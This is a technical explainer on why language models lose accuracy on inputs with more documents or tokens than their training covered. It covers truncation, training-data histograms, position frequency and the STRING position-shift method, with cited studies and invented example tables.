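# When a model is given more inputs than its training data covered: finding, explaining and fixing the drop in performance

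## What it means to give a model more inputs than it was trained on

Each example used to train a language model has a certain number of words, and often a certain number of separate documents, images or solved problems. When users give the model an input that is larger than most or all of those examples by either count, its accuracy may fall. Researchers usually discuss this as length generalization, which means how well a model trained on short inputs does on long ones, but the number of separate items can matter as much as the total length.

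Suppose a company wants a model that answers questions from a bundle of documents, such as the contracts, letters and invoices in one customer's file. Its engineers further train an existing model on archived bundles, each with a question and the correct answer. Nearly all the bundles are small. The model does well in testing and the company releases it. Then users submit 40 documents at a time, and many of the answers are wrong.

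### Tokens, training and position

Before the model processes a bundle, software cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to answer, which here means the instructions, the documents one after another, and the question. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. Forty documents of 500 tokens each come to about 20,000 tokens. This is well within the window of most current models, so the model can process the bundle, though it may not answer well.

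Developers make such a model in stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict the next token in a very large body of general text. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba pretrained on more than 30 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096 tokens, then about 5 trillion more at the same length, then hundreds of billions in sequences of 32,768. After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, as the company in the example did, by training it further on a smaller, task-specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, a common form that Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documents for a widely used training library, each example pairs an input with the desired output, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of that output.

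Instead of fine-tuning the model, which changes its parameters, the engineers could have put a few solved cases in the prompt, each with its documents, question and right answer. Researchers call these in-context examples. They take up room in the prompt, as documents do, and many of the same questions apply to a prompt with 40 of them.

Most current language models are transformers, which process a prompt through attention. For each token, the model computes an attention weight for every earlier token and draws information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. If a question asks when a lease ends, for example, the question's tokens should put much of their weight on the tokens of that date. Attention alone carries little information about word order, so designers add a position signal, which in most recent models depends on the distance between two tokens. The model learns to use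 this signal during training, but a longer prompt can contain distances that never occurred in training. The model still runs on such prompts, but its predictions can get worse. In Hugging Face's *Training Beyond 1M Tokens*, a guide for engineers, the model Qwen3-4B processed a text of 160,000 tokens, about four times its stated limit of 40,960. Its prediction error stayed flat until somewhere past 70,000 tokens and then climbed steadily, ending higher than that of a predictor that ignores the context and uses only how common each token is. A longer prompt also divides the same total attention among more tokens, which is a separate difficulty.

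### When the inputs in use differ from the inputs in training

The training distribution is the mix of examples a model is trained on, including the mix of sizes. Distribution shift means that the inputs in use come from a different mix. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) describes a loss of accuracy under such a shift as normal for machine learning models. In its experiments on image classifiers, models pretrained on large datasets handled shifted data better than their ordinary test accuracy would predict. This advantage peaked partway through fine-tuning and then shrank, in some tests to nothing, even as accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data kept rising. Image classification differs considerably from working with document bundles, so these results are only a reason to suspect a similar effect there.

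The company's model was trained on two distributions, one in pretraining and one in fine-tuning. A prompt of 20,000 tokens may be ordinary for pretraining but far longer than anything in fine-tuning, and pretraining on long inputs does not guarantee a good result. Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on 10,000 strings of nested brackets of at most 40 tokens. The task was to name the bracket that would close the most recent open one. Accuracy was high at the trained lengths but fell to near 50%, about the chance rate, at 20,480 tokens. That is 512 times the fine-tuning maximum but within the 32,768 tokens used in the last pretraining stage. The training strings were random, while the long test strings repeated a fixed open-and-close pattern,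 so length was not the only difference between them.

Fine-tuning on short material does not always do harm, either. *When Long Helps Short* (2025) cites work by Gao and colleagues in which fine-tuning on short texts preserved a model's performance on long ones. The content of the fine-tuning data seems to matter too. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) compares two kinds of fine-tuning on models that combine attention with other types of layer. Training on step-by-step reasoning damaged the models' ability to find a fact in a long text, while training on ordinary instructions largely preserved that ability and often improved it. The engineers therefore cannot conclude that large bundles will fail just because the training bundles were small.

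### Length, count and how much training covered

Adding documents to a prompt increases both input length, the number of tokens in the prompt, and input count, the number of separate items in it (here, documents). Forty 500-token letters and four 5,000-token contracts both total 20,000 tokens, but there are ten times as many letters as contracts. Lengthening each contract with a long appendix increases the input length but leaves the count at four.

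Experiments that separate the number of inputs from their total length show that each can lower performance on its own. *More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) started with questions that came with 20 Wikipedia passages, of which only two to four held the information needed for the answer. It removed some of the other passages and lengthened the remaining ones with text from the same articles, so that the total length and the location of the useful information barely changed. Most of the models scored 5% to 10% better with fewer documents, but Qwen2 was unaffected. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) kept a single problem in each prompt and inserted filler between its facts and its question. With the prompt stretched to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the facts and question exactly for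 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

For either quantity, training support is the number of training examples that had a given value, and the training range runs from the smallest value to the largest. If the company's biggest training bundle held 25 documents, a bundle of 40 is a beyond-range input with zero support. If a handful of training bundles held 40 documents or more, a bundle of 40 is a low-support input, inside the range but rare. Engineers can find the rare examples, inspect them and repeat them in training, but for a beyond-range size somebody has to make new ones. A bundle can also be beyond-range in count but well supported in length, for example when 40 short letters have no more tokens in total than four ordinary contracts.

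The range of input counts in the training dataset may be wider than the range the model actually learned from. By default, the trainer that Hugging Face documents cuts every training sequence at 1,024 tokens and keeps the start. If each document is 500 tokens long, this removes everything after roughly the second document, including the answer, which comes last. If the trainer then scores only answer tokens, as it does by default for data in prompt-and-answer form, the model learns nothing from a large bundle, even though the bundle is still in the company's dataset. The maximum trained length can also be uncertain, even for a well-documented model. Hugging Face takes the trained length of Qwen3-4B from its configuration file, which gives 40,960 tokens, while the *Qwen3 Technical Report* puts the longest pretraining sequences at 32,768.

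### Rival explanations for the drop

The company's engineers will probably blame missing training coverage, meaning that the model could handle 40 documents but had too few examples of that size to learn from. The closest published parallel is an experiment on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching documents with a search tool and adding them to the prompt. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2-9B-Base with 10, 20 or 40 passages per question, or with a varying number. Training with 40 every time gave the best results across test sizes. This fits the engineers' explanation for large prompts but fits less well for small ones, where the model trained only on 40 passages also beat the model whose training had included small numbers. Practice with large prompts apparently taught something that also helped with small ones, perhaps how to ignore unhelpful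 passages.

A second possibility is that the task gets harder. A model can find the end date of one lease from a single document, but to count how many of 40 contracts expire this year, it has to get all 40 right, and each contract is another chance for a mistake. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, tested sixteen models on tasks of this kind, such as counting the positive reviews in a set. They used only items that every model had judged correctly when given that item alone. Success declined slightly at around 20 to 100 items and then collapsed, to below 20% at 2,000. Success correlated more strongly with the number of items (−0.61) than with length (−0.37), where −1 would mean that success always fell as the quantity rose. Padding each item from about 136 tokens to 326 hardly changed the results. This is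 good evidence that the number of items matters for tasks that need every item. It does not rule out missing training coverage as a cause, since the study did not vary the models' training, and prompts with 2,000 items to tally may well have been rare in it.

Adding documents usually also adds irrelevant text, and its effect depends heavily on the kind of text. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, the extra passages concerned the same topics as the question. When they used random Wikipedia passages instead, the larger models improved as the number of documents rose. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* reports that irrelevant passages from a better search tool, which look more like an answer, did more harm than those from a weaker one. A customer's file is full of near-duplicates, such as last year's version of the same contract, so the company should expect its irrelevant text to be the more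 harmful kind.

Distraction cannot fully explain the drop, however. Du and colleagues found substantial drops even when the filler was blank space, and even when they masked it so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question. The masked filler still added distance between the two, so the drop may be related to position information and the distances that training covered. The effect also varied widely. With 30,000 blank tokens inserted, GPT-4o still got every problem right on a simple addition task, and Google's Gemini did slightly better on school mathematics than it had without them.

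The simplest explanation is truncation, in which software drops part of a prompt that exceeds the context window. OpenAI's *Module*, the reference page for one programming interface, describes two truncation settings. By default, a request that is too long fails with an error, which makes the problem visible. Under the automatic setting, the system deletes items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. If the lease was in the first document, the model can't recover its end date because that text has been deleted.

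These explanations call for different repairs, so the company should identify the cause before it spends money on a fix. More training on large bundles addresses missing coverage. If the task has become harder because every item must be right, it may be cheaper to have the model process documents one at a time and use ordinary code to add up the results. Irrelevant text calls for a better search step that passes on fewer documents, and truncation calls for a changed setting or a shorter prompt. A wrong guess can be expensive. For example, if engineers prepare thousands of 40-document training bundles but the trainer cuts each one at 1,024 tokens, they will see no improvement and may wrongly conclude that coverage was never the problem. More than one cause can also be present at once, and I expect this to be common in the company's case.

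### Why the average score looks fine

Like most developers, the company's engineers set aside a random part of their data before training and measured the model's accuracy on it. The test bundles therefore had the same mix of sizes as the training bundles. Suppose one test bundle in a hundred is large, and the model answers 90% of questions correctly on small bundles but only 50% on large ones. Its average accuracy on the test is 89.6%, which is unlikely to prompt an investigation. If half of the bundles that users submit are large, the model's average accuracy for them is 70%.

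*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) shows the same gap under controlled conditions. The experimenters trained models to evaluate expressions, using only problems whose worked solutions were shorter than 595 tokens. On new problems below that threshold, a model that wrote out its reasoning in one continuous text was nearly perfect. Above the threshold, its accuracy fell sharply as the solutions grew longer. A test set drawn at random from the training pool would have contained only problems below the threshold. Similarly, if none of the company's archived bundles exceeds 25 documents, its test set cannot contain a bundle of 40, and the test score does not measure how well the model handles one.

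## Counting training examples by the number of inputs

The average test score can hide a shortage of large bundles, so the company's engineers have to examine the training data directly. They can start with a histogram of how many training examples had one document, how many had two, and so on. It often shows that only a small part of the training range had plenty of examples.

### Choosing what to count

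The engineers first need to choose a unit to count. For document bundles, the obvious choices are tokens and documents. For a chat assistant, the unit might be turns (messages in the conversation). For a model that solves problems in stages, it might be reasoning steps or tool calls, which are requests to other software.

The choice of what to count can change which examples look large. *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes 30,395 training examples of a model using software tools, drawn from three sources. The examples from one source, whose tasks span several applications, are the longest on average (about 20,400 tokens, against roughly 10,000 for the other two sources) and have the most tool calls. They also have the fewest turns by the model (7.6, against about 10), which is possible because a model can make several calls in one turn.

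Experiments disagree about which unit matters most. In the study by Chen and colleagues, failure followed the number of items more closely than the number of tokens. Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026), in *More Images, More Problems?*, found the reverse for models that count objects across several images. Accuracy fell as the prompt grew from 2 images to 35. When they averaged neighboring image tokens, making the sequence four to eight times shorter with the same number of images, accuracy rose significantly. Removing detail from the images without shortening the sequence did not produce the same gain. Accuracy also fell when they kept the prompt at seven images but spread the same number of objects over more of them. The engineers should therefore tabulate tokens, documents and, where they can, the number of documents that hold part of the answer.

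### Building the table

For each training prompt, the engineers count the chosen unit and then add up the prompts at each value. They should report the maximum, the upper percentiles and the absolute number of examples in the tail. (The 95th percentile is the value that 95% of examples do not exceed.) Here is an invented table for the company's 10,000 training prompts:

| Documents in the prompt | Training prompts | Share | Cumulative share |
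|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 7,000 | 70% | 70% |
| 6 to 10 | 2,300 | 23% | 93% |
| 11 to 15 | 600 | 6% | 99% |
| 16 to 19 | 95 | 0.95% | 99.95% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.05% | 100% |
| 21 or more | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The median prompt has five documents at most, the 95th percentile is somewhere between 11 and 15, and only 100 prompts have 16 or more. An engineer who looked only at the maximum might miss this and tell customers that the model can handle 20 documents. Only five examples have 20 documents, so the model has had little chance to learn anything specific to that size. That size will also be hard to test, because a random test set of 1,000 bundles with the same mix has about a 60% chance of containing no 20-document bundle. The engineers should also keep the count for each exact number of documents, because bands can hide gaps. For example, all 95 prompts in the band from 16 to 19 might have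 exactly 16 documents.

Real datasets can be more lopsided than this one. In the data Yuan and colleagues describe, the median example has 9,284 tokens and the 95th percentile is 20,237, but the longest has 1,259,991. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) trained its search models on 522,487 examples that all had exactly 16 documents, each cut to 300 tokens, so there were no training examples with 15 or 17 documents.

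### What engineers can predict from the table

If missing coverage caused the company's trouble, accuracy should stay steady up to about 10 documents and may start to fall well before 21, as examples become scarce. If accuracy falls between two and five documents, where the model had thousands of examples, coverage is a poor explanation.

The engineers cannot tell from the table whether accuracy will fall. *Fast3R* (2025) describes a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. The model was trained with 20 photographs per scene, yet its accuracy per photograph was better with 50 than with 20. However, extra photographs of a scene help the model locate the others, while extra contracts in a customer's file are often irrelevant to the question.

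A model can also fail on numbers that have many training examples. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) trained image generators to draw a requested number of objects. Even with as many as 100,000 training examples, the models struggled to get more than 20% of the numbers exactly right, and they barely improved on requests for more than 30 objects. The paper attributes this to the models' architecture, and more data of the same kind would not have helped much.

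Researchers sometimes blame a failure on training coverage without publishing a table of training example counts. In *WangchanThaiInstruct* (2025), a test of instruction-following in Thai, the model Sailor2-20B scored 8.97 for summarizing the shortest fifth of the inputs and 6.46 for the longest two-fifths. The paper links the drop to the limited length of Sailor2's training data. However, nearly all the other models also did worse on long inputs, so long texts may be harder to summarize.

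Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TurnWise*, have better evidence, because they changed the training data. They compared a model's reply at the end of a conversation with its reply to the same request made alone, and had another model judge which was better. A score below 50% means that the earlier turns made the replies worse. A version of the open model Olmo 3 7B, fine-tuned mostly on single-turn data, scored 30.1%. After further training on 10,000 conversations with two to eight user turns, it scored 42.9%. Most of the gain probably came from practice with several turns rather than from a general improvement, because the model's score on single requests rose by only about one point. The extra training also lowered its score on a test of general knowledge from 66.7 to 61.4. The description "mostly single-turn" doesn't show whether five-turn conversations were much rarer than three-turn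 ones, as a table of counts would.

### What distorts the count

The most common distortion is truncation. The trainer that Yuan and colleagues used cuts off examples at 32,768 tokens, which shortens 957 of them, or 3.15%. The longest input in the dataset was therefore about 38 times as long as the longest the model trained on. Truncation may also lower accuracy. *s1* (2025) fine-tuned a reasoning model twice, once with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which cut off 74% of the examples, and once with a limit of 32,768, which cut off none. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, the first model got 30% right and the second 50%. The paper attributes this to the shorter limit often removing the answer, which gave the first model less practice at stopping to give one. That model wrote about three times as much reasoning per problem as the second. AIME24 has only 30 problems, and on two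 larger tests the models scored within one percentage point of each other, so the size of the effect on accuracy is uncertain.

Trainers also pack several short texts into one sequence to save computing time. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, explains that the developers of the Pythia models did this by cutting a corpus called the Pile into windows of 2,048 tokens, so every training sequence has the same length, whatever the length of the texts inside it. Similarly, if a trainer packs eight five-document bundles into one sequence, the sequence holds 40 documents, but no question in it concerns more than five. Engineers should count bundles before packing and then check what truncation removes.

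Duplicates inflate the count. The five prompts with 20 documents could be one customer's file with five different questions, so the training data would contain only one file of that size. Yuan and colleagues report both the number of examples and the number of distinct requests, which is 28,985. In their data, even identical requests can be different tasks, because the software may start in a different state.

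Which tokens the trainer scores also matters. In pretraining, the model predicts every token in a window, so a window of 2,048 tokens also trains it at every shorter length. If the trainer scores only answers, a 20-document prompt trains the model only at 20 documents. If we use the midpoint of each band in the invented table, prompts with 16 or more documents contain about 3.6% of all the documents but only 1% of the answers, which is the relevant figure for the company's model.

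### Checking two properties at once

Even after these corrections, the 100 large bundles may be too much alike. Suppose the engineers sort them by customer and by where the answer was (again, the numbers are invented):

| Source of the bundle | Answer in first third | Answer in middle third | Answer in last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One insurance company | 78 | 3 | 1 |
| All other customers | 10 | 5 | 3 |

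In 88 of the 100 examples, the answer is in the first third of the bundle. A model could do well on most of them by learning to ignore the rest of the bundle. If a law firm submits 18 documents and the answer is near the end, at most three training examples cover that case.

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, show how much such combinations can matter. They trained a small model to count characters in text up to 99 and black stones in pictures of a Go board up to 49. It made no mistakes within those limits, but at 50 stones its accuracy on pictures fell to zero, even though it could count 50 characters in text. Practice with large numbers in text did not carry over to pictures. If the company's large training bundles were all typed text and its users submit scans, the engineers should count typed and scanned bundles separately.

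In that experiment, the number of objects was also the answer. When a user asks how many contracts expire this year, the number of documents only limits the answer, which can't be larger than the number of documents in the bundle. Large answers are therefore even rarer in training than large bundles, and answers above 20 never occur. For questions like this, the engineers should also count the training examples by answer.

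Adding items can also increase a mismatch in content. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) found that models did worse when the prompt held more than one worked example. The paper attributes this to differences between the test and training examples, which grew with each added example. When the difference was small, more examples helped.

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) describes an extreme case in which short sequences use only one part of the vocabulary and long sequences use only the rest. A model trained on short sequences then learns nothing about the tokens in long ones. Because the switch can happen at any length, no training length is guaranteed to be enough. The paper therefore has to assume some regularity between short and long sequences to prove that a given training length is sufficient.

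Engineers can't check every combination. With 20 sizes, ten customers and three answer positions, there are 600 combinations, so 10,000 prompts would put an average of about 17 in each. Some of the combinations won't matter, either. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) tested a classifier on photographs of data-center hardware and grouped the results by how many training images came from the same website. For sites with fewer than 100 training images, accuracy was 60.3%, almost exactly what the mix of hardware types would predict. For sites with 10,000 or more, it was 62.0%, about four points below the prediction. More training images from a site did not make the classifier better on that site's photographs. The kind of site did matter, as photographs from refurbishers were much easier to classify than the rest. The company should likewise adjust for differences between customers before it blames size,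 since its large bundles may come from customers whose documents are harder to read.

### Why there is no minimum number

The number of training examples needed at each input size varies too much between tasks for a fixed rule such as "at least 100 examples at every size". *Automated sign detection across the Electronic Babylonian Library* (2026) trained a model to find cuneiform signs in images. Most of the rarest signs, with 92 to 104 training examples each, scored between 0.23 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, not far below the 0.26 to 0.38 of the most common signs. But one sign with fewer than 100 examples scored zero, and a catch-all category for unclear signs scored only 0.122 with 10,740 examples.

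Frequency was a better guide in *DRAGON* (2026), which assigns topic labels to software projects. The correlation between the logarithm of a label's frequency and the share of cases in which the label was among the model's top five guesses was 0.859. For labels with about six examples, the top guess was right just 3.4% of the time. (These appear to be counts of test examples, so the number in training was probably higher.)

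*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of how models learn rare facts, gives a plausible reason why rarity does harm. A fact's expected effect on the model's parameters is proportional to its frequency in training, and rare facts produce few, noisy updates that later training on common material can overwrite. The survey also notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a rare fact.

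Sizes differ from facts and labels, however, because what a model learns from bundles of 12 documents may help it with bundles of 18. *The Imitation Game* (2025) kept the total number of training problems fixed and replaced some short ones with longer ones. The smallest replacement it tested made one-tenth of the problems medium and one-tenth long, and it found that a small amount of long data was enough to reach the best performance. In the paper's method, the model writes out its work one small step at a time, like a Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer). The steps look much the same in long and short problems, which probably explains why the model needed so few long ones.

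The fine-tuning table also omits pretraining. If the base model has already learned to find facts across long texts with many documents, a few large bundles may be enough for it to apply that ability to the new task. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) compared the natural mix of document lengths with a mix that had more long examples. On tests of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, the natural mix was 1.3 and 1.7 points better for two kinds of training task and almost the same for the third, so having fewer long examples did no visible harm. However, the bracket experiment by Takashiro and colleagues showed that pretraining doesn't guarantee this result.

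Balancing the sizes may matter more when the number is itself the answer. *SITUATE* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Paiss and colleagues taught CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to count objects. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 33% to 50%. Accuracy reached 76% only after they filtered the data strictly and made small and large numbers about equally common. They made both changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the balance.

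### When the training data are closed

The company can count its own bundles, but it usually can't count what a supplier used for pretraining unless the corpus is open. The Pythia models were trained on a public corpus in a reproducible order, so a researcher can establish which text each model saw and when. Izzo used an index of the Pile to count how often each token followed a given string, and compared those frequencies with the models' predictions. The two were almost identical for about a fifth of the strings in a sample chosen to cover different lengths and frequencies, but they differed considerably for many others. Even exact counts therefore explain only part of a model's behavior.

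For other models, engineers depend on published descriptions. A useful one gives percentiles, the maximum, the number of examples above the truncation limit and a breakdown by source, as Yuan and colleagues do. Many engineers will have only a stated context window, which doesn't show what the training data covered. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives sequence lengths, which are more informative, but a sequence of 32,768 tokens could be one long book chapter or dozens of short articles packed together.

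### Measuring the distance between sets of prompts

A company can also compare its training prompts with its users' prompts, using a general measure of how similar two sets of text are, such as MAUVE. Software turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, groups similar texts, and compares how the two sets are distributed among the groups. A score near 1 means the sets are alike, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap.

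*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) applies MAUVE and three other measures to real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Random samples of these prompts had an average MAUVE score of 0.96 when compared with each other. The score was 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, 0.61 between prompts from different groups of users, and 0.05 between prompts from different places.

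They then fine-tuned one model on the mismatched prompts and another on prompts from the same period, user group or place as the test, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The mismatched model lost 44% of the comparisons over time and won 37%. In the comparisons across user groups and in those across places, it lost about 88% and won 2% or less. MAUVE was a poor guide to the size of the loss, since scores of 0.61 and 0.05 went with nearly the same result. It was a better guide within the comparisons over time, where the prompts became less alike and the losses increased as the gap between training and testing grew. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, stayed close to its value for random samples and would have done little to predict the losses.

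None of these scores showed what had changed. To find out, Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts and noticed that later ones tended to be longer and more elaborate, with explicit instructions about format. A histogram of prompt lengths would probably have shown the first change immediately, but it would have missed the differences in language and culture that they found between places. Engineers have to choose what a histogram counts, whereas MAUVE can detect changes nobody expected.

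The company could use both by comparing its large training bundles with large bundles from users, so that the score does not mainly reflect a difference in size. But it has only 100 training prompts with 16 or more documents, and Seegmiller and Preum used 1,000 prompts from each set they compared. With so few prompts, the engineers would probably learn more by reading 30 bundles from each set.

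## Counting how often each distance between tokens was trained

So far the engineers have given each training prompt a single size. But the position signal usually depends on the distance between two tokens (their relative position), and one prompt contains many distances. In a bundle of 40 letters with 500 tokens each, followed by a question, a date in the first letter can be almost 20,000 tokens from the question. The number of times a distance occurs in the training data is its position frequency. A histogram of sequence lengths overstates how often the model was trained on long distances. A sequence of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 pairs of neighboring tokens but only one pair that is 2,047 tokens apart.

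### From sequence lengths to distances

An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, give a formula for the position frequency of a distance i:

f(i) = the sum, over all training sequences s, of max(length of s − i, 0)

A sequence of n tokens has n − i pairs at distance i, or none if i is n or more. (Distance 0 pairs each token with itself, so f(0) is the total number of tokens.) Suppose a training set has 90 sequences of 512 tokens and 10 of 2,048:

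| Distance i | Pairs in the 90 short sequences | Pairs in the 10 long sequences | f(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46,080 | 20,480 | 66,560 |
| 256 | 23,040 | 17,920 | 40,960 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| 1,536 | 0 | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| 2,047 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In a histogram of 100 sequence lengths, ten sequences have the full 2,048 tokens, and they hold almost a third of all the tokens. But only 16% of token pairs are 1,024 or more tokens apart, and only ten pairs are 2,047 tokens apart.

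An and colleagues found similar shares in SlimPajama, a public pretraining corpus of 627 billion tokens. With the text cut into sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, distances of 1,024 or more made up less than 20% of all occurrences, and distances of 1,536 or more made up less than 5%. Short documents are only part of the reason. If every sequence had exactly 2,048 tokens, the shares would still be only about 25% and 6%, because a long distance fits into a sequence in fewer places than a short one. Collecting more long documents therefore helps little if the trainer still cuts them at 2,048 tokens. Raising the limit helps much more. A sequence of 4,096 tokens contains the distance 2,047 2,049 times, while the same text cut in half contains it twice.

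An and colleagues call this pattern "left-skewed" because the high counts are at the left of the chart. Statisticians would call it right-skewed, because they name a skew after its long tail. Several later papers also use "left-skewed" the way An and colleagues do.

### Which pairs to count

When a trainer packs several texts into one sequence, the right count depends on whether a token can attend to the texts before its own. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining Trinity Large with attention kept within each document, and the smaller Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini without that restriction. The formula should therefore use the lengths of the separate documents for Trinity Large and the lengths of the packed sequences for the smaller models. Using the packed lengths gives higher counts at long distances, but many of the extra pairs connect unrelated documents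 and probably teach a model little about finding relevant text.

The formula suits pretraining, but the company's trainer scores only the answers. When a 20,000-token bundle ends with a 20-token answer, the answer tokens attend across almost every distance up to 20,000, and each of those distances is trained about 20 times. Long distances are therefore rare in training only because large bundles are rare. This count is approximate because the document tokens also attend to one another, and training on the answer indirectly adjusts how they do so.

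Even a correct count includes many pairs that teach the model nothing. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues measured how much text a prediction needs in *Short-Context Dominance* (2025). They took next-token predictions that a language model had made correctly and confidently, hid all but the last 32 tokens of the preceding text, and then revealed more until the model was right again. For 75% to 80% of the sampled predictions, the last 96 tokens were enough, even in government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. The share for all tokens could be lower, because the study left out tokens that the model could not predict, and some of those may depend on distant text. Still, a model can probably predict most of a long document well without learning to use its long distances, so f(i) is best read as an upper limit on useful training.

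### Why rarity might matter

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue mathematically in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that models learn rare positions poorly. Their argument is about positions late in a sequence, but it also applies to long distances. Each training step uses the gradient of the model's error to adjust the parameters slightly and reduce that error. Let p be the probability that a given distance contributes to the gradient at a step, and suppose that a single contribution is never larger than some constant C. The expected contribution per step is then at most C × p. After T steps of size η, that distance has moved the parameters by at most η × T × C × p on average. If the attention weight changes at most L times as fast as the parameters, its expected change is at most L × η × T × C × p. As p approaches zero, the attention weight at that distance stays close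 to its untrained value.

The product T × p is the expected number of steps to which the distance contributes. A distance that contributes to 1% of 10,000 steps therefore has the same limit as one that contributes to 0.1% of 100,000 steps. If the argument is right, engineers should consider the absolute count as well as the share.

However, the proof has a gap because it bounds only the part of each update that comes from the rare distance itself and ignores everything else that changes the same parameters. A transformer uses one set of parameters for all distances, so training at 500 tokens also changes what the model does at 5,000. The argument works best for older designs that learn a separate set of numbers for each position, since nothing else trains the numbers for a rare position. Most current models instead compute the position signal from a fixed rule, so experiments are needed to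 determine whether rarity harms them.

### Two models with different training lengths

An and colleagues pretrained two 1.3-billion-parameter models on SlimPajama, one with sequences of up to 2,048 tokens (2K) and the other with up to 4,096 (4K). Each trained on 1 trillion tokens. After every 10 billion tokens, they measured the model's effective context length, the longest input on which it still passed a test. They hid four six-digit numbers ("needles") in a long text and asked for them at the end. The model had to recover at least two exactly. They lengthened the text by 128 tokens at a time until the model failed, with 500 trials at each length.

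Both models reached an effective length of 1,024 tokens after about 300 billion tokens of training. By 400 billion tokens, the 4K model had reached about 1,400, which took the 2K model around 1 trillion. But the two models' curves matched when the researchers plotted effective length against position frequency instead of total training. At an effective length of 1,280, for example, each model had trained on the distance 1,280 about 100 billion times.

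A rough calculation shows why the two measures of training differ so much. If every sequence had been full length, the distance 1,400 would have occurred about 263 billion times in the 4K model's first 400 billion tokens and about 316 billion times in the 2K model's 1 trillion. The real numbers were lower because many texts are short. On this estimate, the 2K model was trained on 2.5 times as much text but only 1.2 times as many examples of that distance.

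An and colleagues varied the training length and the amount of training, and kept the corpus and the model design the same. Position frequency changed along with the two things they varied, so the match between the curves is a correlation. Longer sequences also give a model more of a document before each prediction, and they keep together passages that a 2K limit would separate. Either could improve retrieval at a distance even if position frequency had no effect. The comparison also covers only two small models, and the researchers note that they did not study pretraining lengths above 4K.

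They also tested 13 models from other developers at their full training lengths. All 13 failed most often when the needles were in the first third of the text, farthest from the question. This fits the explanation, but having few token pairs at long distances does not always cause failures. Llama 3 8B scored 99.8% at its full 8K length, although no mix of sequences up to 8K can put more than about a quarter of the pairs in the upper half of the distance range. Performance may depend on the absolute number of pairs at each distance, as in the argument by Mohsin and colleagues. The public model TinyLlama-1.1B scored 38.0% after 1 trillion training tokens and 69.8% after 3 trillion, when each distance had presumably occurred about three times as often, though longer training also improves a model in other ways.

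### Replacing rare distances without retraining

The paper's strongest evidence comes from changing the distances a trained model uses. Most recent open models encode position with Rotary Position Embedding (RoPE), which rotates the numbers that represent each token by angles that depend on the token's position. When the model compares two tokens, the effect of these rotations depends only on the difference between the tokens' positions. An engineer can therefore make the model treat two tokens as closer together than they are, without changing the text or the parameters.

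An and colleagues call their method STRING, for "shifted rotary position embedding". They illustrate it with a sequence of nine tokens in which distances of 6 or more count as rare. The table follows the last token as it looks back at all nine, from the first token to itself:

| Step | Distances the model uses |
|---|---|
| Original | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Drop the rare distances | –, –, –, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
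| Shift the frequent ones three places to the left | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 |
| Add a local window (here, of 1) to the shifted ones | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 |

After the shift, the token three places back has distance 0, as if it were the last token. This would disrupt how the model handles nearby words, which it relies on to write fluent text. The local window prevents this by adding a small amount to every shifted distance. In an example this small, the window brings back one of the rare distances, but in a real model it barely changes the largest distances. For Llama 3.1, with a context window of 128K tokens, the method subtracts about 42K from every distance of 42K or more and then adds 128. The largest distance falls from 128K to about 86K.

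STRING also puts the text out of order. In Llama 3.1, a token 42K back appears to be 128 tokens away, while one slightly nearer still appears to be almost 42K away. One might expect this to confuse the model badly, but scores mostly rose:

| Model | Test | Unmodified | With STRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven base models (average) | Four needles | 67.8 | 85.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RULER | 77.0 | 80.0 |
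| Llama 3.1 70B | RULER | 66.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2 72B | RULER | 53.7 | 84.6 |
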